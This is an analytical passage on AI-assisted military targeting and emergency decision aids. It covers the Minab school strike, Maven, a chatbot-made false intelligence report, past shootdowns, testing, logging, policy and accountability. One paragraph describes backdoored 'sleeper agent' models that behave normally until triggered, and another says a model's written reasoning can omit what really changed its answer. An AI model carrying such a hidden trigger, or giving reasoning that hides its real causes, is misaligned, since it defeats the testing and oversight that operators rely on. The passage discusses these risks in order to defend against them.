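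No member of Central Command's civilian harm mitigation team reviewed the Minab site, though the team might have started from different evidence. Such teams map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon launched this strategy in 2022 and the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Bloomberg's sources said that cuts of roughly 90 per cent across several teams left fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

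The cuts do not fully explain this, because the officials also described a decision to leave the team out of planning. Its review was routine in recent years but never mandatory. The team might not have found the mistake, but it would have had a better chance than another reader of the same database, because people who map where civilians are have a reason to look for schools.

Commanders can also order target vetting, in which officials consider new images and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this for the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable". Central Command did vet targets before the attack, according to the June account. But officials could find the 2019 remark during vetting only if somebody searched the unconnected tool or obtained a new image.

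### What the software contributed

The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the strike on a school in Iran was probably due to an intelligence error on the target list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame humans rather than AI. No public evidence shows that an AI chose the school as a target on its own.

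The same kind of mistake has happened without Maven. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but had the wrong location for it. The databases that should have warned the planners still placed the embassy at an address it had left years earlier.

The Belgrade case shows that an error like the one at Minab can happen without Maven, but it doesn't show that Maven had no effect at Minab. The site was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and planners then recommended it for the first day. The public accounts do not explain how much of that recommendation came from the software, or whether the screen showed the age of the record. It is also impossible to tell from them whether planners working more slowly would have removed the school from the target list. The officials' claim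 that some staff relied too much on AI is therefore plausible, but nobody outside the investigation can measure how much this contributed to the error.

A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. A contract can settle who is liable for a mistake, but a planner using the tool is unlikely to have read it. A line beside each target, such as "last confirmed by image: 2018", would have been more useful to that planner.

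### The UN finding and the number of dead

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission reported that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was the war crime of indiscriminate attack. The mission reached the same conclusion about an attack in Lamerd that killed 22 people. Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires.

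White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab strike, although some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US had carried it out.

The number of dead is also uncertain. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 civilians, and Lawfare gave at least 175 people. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead in June, including an estimated 120 children, and more than 150 in September, including at least 123 children. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives more than 100 schoolchildren. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, records the names and ages of the dead,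 so it can count only people it has identified. The lower figures may therefore reflect stricter methods and do not show that fewer people died.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In Minab, a correct observation never reached the people who needed it. A few weeks or months later, in the spring of 2026, a false claim did get through in a US intelligence report, which said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

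Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined this with public sources and secret intercepted signals, and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found out how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation.

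The error arose in fusion, and the analyst's presentation made it harder to notice. Commanders are used to trusting documents in that format, and this one gave no sign that its central claim came from a chatbot. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the chatbot recommended a boarding. People concluded that a boarding was warranted from a false statement about the situation, as they can with any status display.

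The analyst could have caught the mistake by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest and the intercepted signals. A second analyst could have done the same before the report went out, and commanders could have asked for the report's sources before they sent up aircraft. The check that eventually stopped the operation needed no new technology, and doing it a day earlier would have saved much of the effort. A provenance record would have made the check easier. If the report had included the line "cargo identified by chatbot, not checked against the manifest", somebody would probably have asked for that check at once.

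CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made up its conclusion. That is likely, but the chatbot could instead have misread an ambiguous term or repeated a source's mistake. The account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said it almost started a war. A boarding might have led to fighting with China, but nobody can know whether it would have.

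One source also told CNN that this was not an isolated incident. There is no public count of such incidents, and one would be hard to make because people learn of a false report only if somebody checks it. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* cites intelligence experts who say that parts of the government use different tools under different rules, with no common standard for verifying their output. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, several of CNN's sources thought that young analysts in particular tend not to question these tools enough. Older officials blamed pressure to produce reports faster. Neither explanation has been tested, but a second reader would be most useful to a young analyst under pressure.

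### The USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Official inquiries into two earlier cases give more reliable detail, because investigators published findings from recordings and interviews.

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending and had sent a military code they associated with an Iranian F-14 fighter.

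The sailor who read the military code probably attributed it to the wrong aircraft. He had apparently left his equipment pointed at the airport from which the flight had taken off, where it could pick up a signal from a different aircraft. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time.

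Anyone who compared two altitude readings a few seconds apart could have seen that the aircraft was climbing. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, and the inquiry recommended studying a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The inquiry attributed the crew's misreadings largely to stress and to their expectation of an attack. A better screen might have overcome that expectation, but the inquiry could not establish that it would have.

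The Patriot shootdowns came closer to a direct software error. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing its two crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot system had used the aircraft's flight path to classify it as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery was working alone because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could not easily ask anyone else what the object was.

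The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising general kinds of threat and had not prepared them to identify false alarms. The inquiry also concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile, and the crew could not know how often the system was wrong.

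A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a wider review in 2005. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of about 4,600 friendly flights to each enemy missile. If a system wrongly classified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The task force found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, in which most tracks would be hostile, but not a campaign in which most aircraft were friendly. The task force recommended giving operators more control and improving the links between air-defence systems so that crews would know where friendly aircraft were.

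### Maven's record in Somalia

Single cases can't show whether a system makes errors more or less common. Shabibi (2026) tries to answer this for Maven's early years in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026. The analysis compares civilian harm before and after December 2017, when the software reached the US base at Baledogle in Somalia, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi finds that civilian harm rose after Maven arrived, and finds no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

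A rise in civilian deaths after December 2017 could have causes other than Maven. In March 2017 President Trump had declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes. US Africa Command reported 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. More strikes would probably kill more civilians even if targeting accuracy stayed the same.

Total civilian deaths can rise even when each strike kills fewer civilians on average. If strikes killed an average of 0.3 civilians each before the software arrived and 0.2 afterwards (both rates are invented), 35 strikes at the old rate would kill about 10 civilians, and 63 at the new rate would kill about 13.

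Dividing deaths by strikes doesn't fully isolate Maven's effect. If Maven found targets faster, it may have made some of the additional strikes possible, and the deaths they caused would be part of its effect. The recording of deaths also changed. Investigations like the detailed one Amnesty International published in 2019 on US strikes in Somalia reveal deaths that nobody would have counted earlier.

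A stronger analysis would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not. Outsiders can't do this, because the number of US strikes that Maven's algorithms aided is still classified. They could instead compare Somalia with a country where the rules for strikes loosened in the same way but the software arrived later. If harm per strike rose equally in both, Maven would be an unlikely cause. Somalia may also be a poor guide to other wars. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts.

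Shabibi also describes a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, in which Maven's role is clearer. Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

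In that case the detection was correct, since there was a vehicle on the road. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was concluding that its occupants were a threat. The published account attributes only the detection to the software. But without that detection, nobody would have had to judge the vehicle during a raid, so software that finds more objects also gives people more chances to misjudge them.

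### Claims of speed and precision

Officials have described AI-assisted targeting as fast and precise. Admiral Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. On 2 March 2026, two days after the Minab strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the Iran campaign "the most lethal and precise air power campaign in history" (The Intercept, 2026).

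The claim of speed has reasonable support. Bloomberg's sources said the time needed to produce target lists fell from hours to minutes, and Airwars found that far more sites were targeted in the first days of the war than in any recent US or Israeli campaign.

The missiles at Minab hit the site the planners had chosen, but the planners had chosen the wrong site. The evidence on how accurately planners choose targets is thin and unfavourable. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably improved since then, but better object recognition would not have saved the school, because the planners were working from a wrong description of the building.

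To support the claim, the Pentagon would have to publish the share of targets that turned out to be what planners thought they were, with and without the software. Speed makes that share more important. If one record in 500 is wrong and reviewers miss it, a campaign making 1,000 strikes a day will hit the wrong kind of place about twice a day, while one making 100 strikes a day will do so about once every five days. The slower campaign might eventually hit the same 1,000 targets, but after the first mistake its planners would have time to check the list for others.

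## Testing, rules and responsibility

Most of the mistakes behind strikes like the one at Minab were discovered only after someone had acted on them. An organisation can find some such mistakes earlier by testing an advisory system together with its operators, using inputs as unreliable as those they will get in real use.

### A test that could justify fielding

Suppose the fire service recruits 60 crew leaders and puts each through ten staged fires, five with the system and five with only the radio, gauges and plans that crews use now. It assigns the fires at random, and no leader sees the same fire twice. This gives 300 decisions by leaders with the system and 300 by leaders without it. The service also runs the system on the same fires without a leader and records the action it ranks first.

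The decision to field the system depends on how leaders perform with and without it. Testing the software alone helps explain the result. If the software alone outperforms the leaders who use it, the service should improve training and the display before paying for a better model.

Some of the staged fires need bad inputs. The floor plan may predate a bricked-up doorway, a tracker may fail, or a false location signal may look precise. These faults should be more common in the test than in real use, or 300 fires will contain too few of them. The fire service then has to report the results for each fault separately, because the overall error rate depends on how common the faults are. Suppose leaders with the system make a serious error in 20 per cent of fires with an outdated plan and 1 per cent of the others. The overall rate is 1.4 per cent if one plan in 50 is outdated, and 4.8 per cent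 in a district where one in five is.

Ordinary trials will almost never find some kinds of deception. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn of "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally until a trigger appears. If the trigger never came up in trials, good results are little evidence that the model hasn't been tampered with. The buyer also needs to know who could have altered the model, and should pay specialists to test it by attacking it.

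Tests also need realistic time pressure. Leaders should wear breathing equipment and answer radio calls while the fire grows, because at a desk with a minute to think, they would catch errors that they would miss in the corridor.

The service should define what counts as a serious error before the first trial, and measure speed and harm on the same scale. In the earlier example, each second of delay added 0.3 to the expected loss, so a system that saves ten seconds per decision reduces the expected loss by 3. Killing the whole crew counts as a loss of 300, so one extra decision in 100 with that result would cancel the gain.

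### What 300 clean trials show

If the leaders using the system make no serious error in their 300 decisions, the 95 per cent upper bound on their error rate is still about 1 per cent, by the 3/n rule of thumb. Leaders with a 1 per cent error rate would make 300 decisions without a serious error about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). At that rate, a service that makes 2,000 such decisions a year could make 20 serious errors a year. A single error in the 300 decisions would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 decisions without a serious error, or 500 from each leader.

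Even the 1 per cent figure assumes that the trials are independent. If the service staged only 15 different fires and used each one 20 times, and the outcome depended entirely on the fire, it would have only 15 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 18 per cent.

Comparing two groups also takes many decisions. The service needs about 680 in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in right decisions from 85 to 90 per cent, and about 2,300 in each group for the same chance of detecting a fall in serious errors from 2 to 1 per cent. Running the software alone on thousands of recorded cases is much cheaper, so it makes sense to do that first and concentrate the staged fires on the situations where the software does badly.

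A test result applies only to the version tested. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval. The same rule would suit advisory systems if it also covered changes to data, because a new map database can change the advice even when the code stays the same.

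Staging 600 fires after every update is impractical, so the service could run each new version on 1,000 stored cases and have experienced officers review those where the advice has changed. They could get through 30 such cases in a day or so. The service should repeat the trial with people if any of the changes is serious or if the display has changed. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update can make software more accurate but its users' decisions worse, because the new errors may come in cases where people had learned to trust the old version.

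### Reconstructing a decision

After an accident, investigators need to know what the operator saw and when. For the corridor, an adequate log might contain:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with times and sources | Thermal detection, 02:13:40; window report, typed 02:14:10, observer unknown |
| Software and settings | Model version; floor plan dated 2019; loss of 300 for the crew |
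| Options, in the order shown | Search, 80.8; withdraw, 87.5; no others generated |
| Confidence | Man in bedroom, 0.875; flashover, 0.13 |
| Time taken | Shown 02:14:25; answered 02:14:31 |
| Operator's response | Rejected; crew withdrew |

An investigator with this log could see that the window report had no known observer and that the software never accounted for the ladder. If the log recorded only "advice: search; response: rejected", the investigator might blame the leader for ignoring good advice.

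The log should keep the exact output, since a language model may answer differently on a second run. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the military to preserve models' written reasoning. This reasoning is worth keeping, but investigators shouldn't treat it as proof of what caused the advice, because it often leaves out a hint that changed the model's answer.

The Pentagon already requires part of such a record for software that AI helps to write. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that guidance in force since September 2026 requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. Teams must also treat AI-written code as unverified and remain fully accountable for it. The guidance doesn't cover recommendations to an operator, though a wrong recommendation can do harm much faster than an error in code still awaiting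 review.

Logs are also useful before an accident. If one reviewer approved 400 recommendations in an hour, an average of nine seconds each, a supervisor can see that in the logs and intervene.

### US military policy

Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It requires that the design of both kinds let people apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

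Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think policymakers have neglected such software because a person still makes the final decision, even though the software has already narrowed the choice. They are largely right, though the directive does cover advice built into a weapon, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that points out possible targets to its operator. A separate planning program in a headquarters is not a weapon under that definition, even if its output determines what the weapons hit. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system.

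In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no public report of a new version. The order concerns autonomy in weapon systems and doesn't specifically ask the Pentagon to add advisory software to the directive.

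According to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Trump's memo places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with an external regulator. But the memo's accountability clause is about censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and doesn't settle who is responsible for a bad recommendation in combat.

Other documents mention advisory systems. Davidovic notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, a memorandum calling for an "AI-first" fighting force, promises to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. In April the military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the new text warns against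 relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tool they use. The doctrine also anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

The Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI apply more widely but are not binding in the way a directive is. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them meant to improve tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the ten projects said their requirements did not align with the principles, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously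 after deployment. The office that helps to teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, an official who doesn't know whether monitoring will happen probably hasn't budgeted for it.

In December 2025 the GAO found that Pentagon-wide policies did not describe specific processes for applying leading practices to testing, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Trump's memorandum orders standardised test methods for AI, but it also calls for the most advanced models to be available to national security staff "without delay". Both are possible only if much of the retesting is automatic.

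The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University recommends that commanders set the time, place and circumstances in which units may use an advisory system, and adjust its settings as the risk changes. It also recommends that operators train on the system's limits, and that those involved in lethal operations pass an examination for their role. Units should recertify regularly and share performance data with specialists who can evaluate it. A responsible AI officer in each unit would record software faults and user mistakes, much as safety officers already record mishaps.

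Deployment criteria could come directly from test results. If a system makes many more errors with old records, a commander can forbid its use on records more than a year old until somebody has checked them. The operators' examination should include wrong advice that looks right, since an operator who can list a system's weaknesses may still miss one in practice.

### The case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly with military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He was complaining about staffing and committee cycles that take months and years. He gave no figures comparing the two risks, but delay does cause harm. An attack drone flying at 40 metres a second covers two kilometres in 50 seconds, and soldiers whose warning system is still awaiting approval have to face the drone without that system.

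Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone equipment in a September memo. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and officials should give interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Officials may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This limit on repeat reviews is sensible if a new model or data source counts as a material change. However, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and ExecutiveGov mentions no such requirement for approvals. If only refusals require an explanation, officials will approve some equipment they doubt.

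Whether to wait for a trial depends on the probability that the system is harmful. Suppose a dispatch aid would save 12 lives a year if it works and cause 30 extra deaths a year if it doesn't. If the chance that it doesn't work is 10 per cent, introducing it at once instead of after a six-month trial would save 3.9 lives on average (0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 15). If the chance is 30 per cent, introducing it at once would cause 0.3 extra deaths on average (0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 15). Both results assume that the service would notice the harm after six months and stop using the aid, which it can do only if it keeps measuring outcomes.

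A service can introduce a decision aid in stages. The aid can first run on live calls without showing staff its recommendations, so that its errors hurt nobody. The service can then introduce it in half of its districts, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. This lets some callers benefit early while the service tests the aid.

A trial delays a system's approval once, while a check by the operator adds time to every decision made with it. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Elise Annett (2026) argues that advantage is shifting to forces that can coordinate land, sea, air, space and cyber operations faster than unaided people can. This case for speed is plausible for missile defence, where waiting may mean losing the ship. It is less persuasive for a fixed building on a target list, because the building will still be there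 the next day. Annett herself wants to measure power by the quality of decisions, including control over escalation.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the main law for civilian services in Europe. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override them and understand their limits. Those people must also be able to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias. This requirement applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

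Requiring awareness is a modest step, because the students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Another article may do more good, because it requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months.

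The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritizes police, firefighters or medical aid, or triages emergency patients. Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest alert would probably qualify. The leader's device in the corridor is harder to classify, because it advises a crew that a dispatcher has already sent. It might count only as a safety component of regulated protective equipment.

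None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. A dispatch centre that buys software today can still ask for the logs and oversight features in its contract, which would be cheaper than adding them in 2027.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The same triage program could therefore count as high-risk in a city ambulance but fall outside the Act in an army ambulance. If the army lent its version to a civilian relief operation, the Act would apply to that use.

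### The duty of precaution

Soldiers still have to follow international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. It requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that it must take feasible precautions.

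A precaution is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances, so good software can increase what the law requires. Comparing 1,000 old records with public maps might take analysts several days but a program only minutes. Once that program exists, a planner has less excuse for skipping the comparison. The time available also matters, and planners who choose the day of an attack partly set their own deadline, unlike a crew facing an incoming missile.

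Governments are also negotiating rules for autonomous weapons. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted to adopt binding rules quickly, but every member has to agree, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the talks will continue for two more years. Even a treaty might not cover advisory systems. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit* explains that the usual definition covers weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, which excludes software that recommends an attack to an operator.

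### Who answers for the result

A soldier with five seconds to accept or reject a target might accept it and hit a clinic that a database still lists as a barracks. People usually blame someone for a bad result only if that person could have known better and acted differently. The soldier could not have checked in five seconds whether the database was right. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure elsewhere in the system as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

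Excusing the soldier completely would also be wrong. Five seconds may be enough to notice an ambulance at the door, and an operator who is never held responsible has little reason to look. A fair rule would hold operators responsible for what they could see and do in the time they had. If they could see and do almost nothing, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the five-second limit.

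Annett holds that faster combat does not lessen human accountability. Her view still allows the soldier to be excused, because she wants people to exercise authority throughout a decision and not only at a single point of approval. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would name one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. This would stop people from blaming one another, but it would be unfair if the named person were the soldier and not the officer who set the pace. They also want people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. Reviewing 1,000 targets at four stages, with ten minutes per review, would take about 667 hours, or 83 eight-hour shifts. An army can do that for a planned campaign if it is willing to start a little later.

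Davidovic goes further, arguing that a person who approves the output of a fusion agent can't exercise the judgement that proposed international rules require. A commander who deployed the agent knowing its tested error rate could still answer for that choice. But this requires someone to have tested the agent, and there are no public test results for agents that fuse battlefield data.

Criminal law may hold no one responsible for a fatal mistake, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness, and the mistake may consist of small oversights by a dozen people. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) calls for rules on autonomous weapons that go beyond individual intent. The law already does this to some extent, because a state must make reparation for its forces' violations even if no individual is guilty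 of a crime. Reparation can compensate a family, but it leaves any errors in the database uncorrected.

Holding the people who control an error's cause responsible does more to prevent the next one. Developers should publish error rates for the conditions they tested, state which checks the software does not make, and warn users before an update changes its advice. Data owners should date every record and make sure corrections reach every system holding a copy. Commanders and fire chiefs choose where operators may use the system, how fast they must work and how the software weighs one life against another. A chief who knows that the flashover estimate was never tested in timber buildings and doesn't tell the crews should answer for a death that results, even though their leader gave the order to search.
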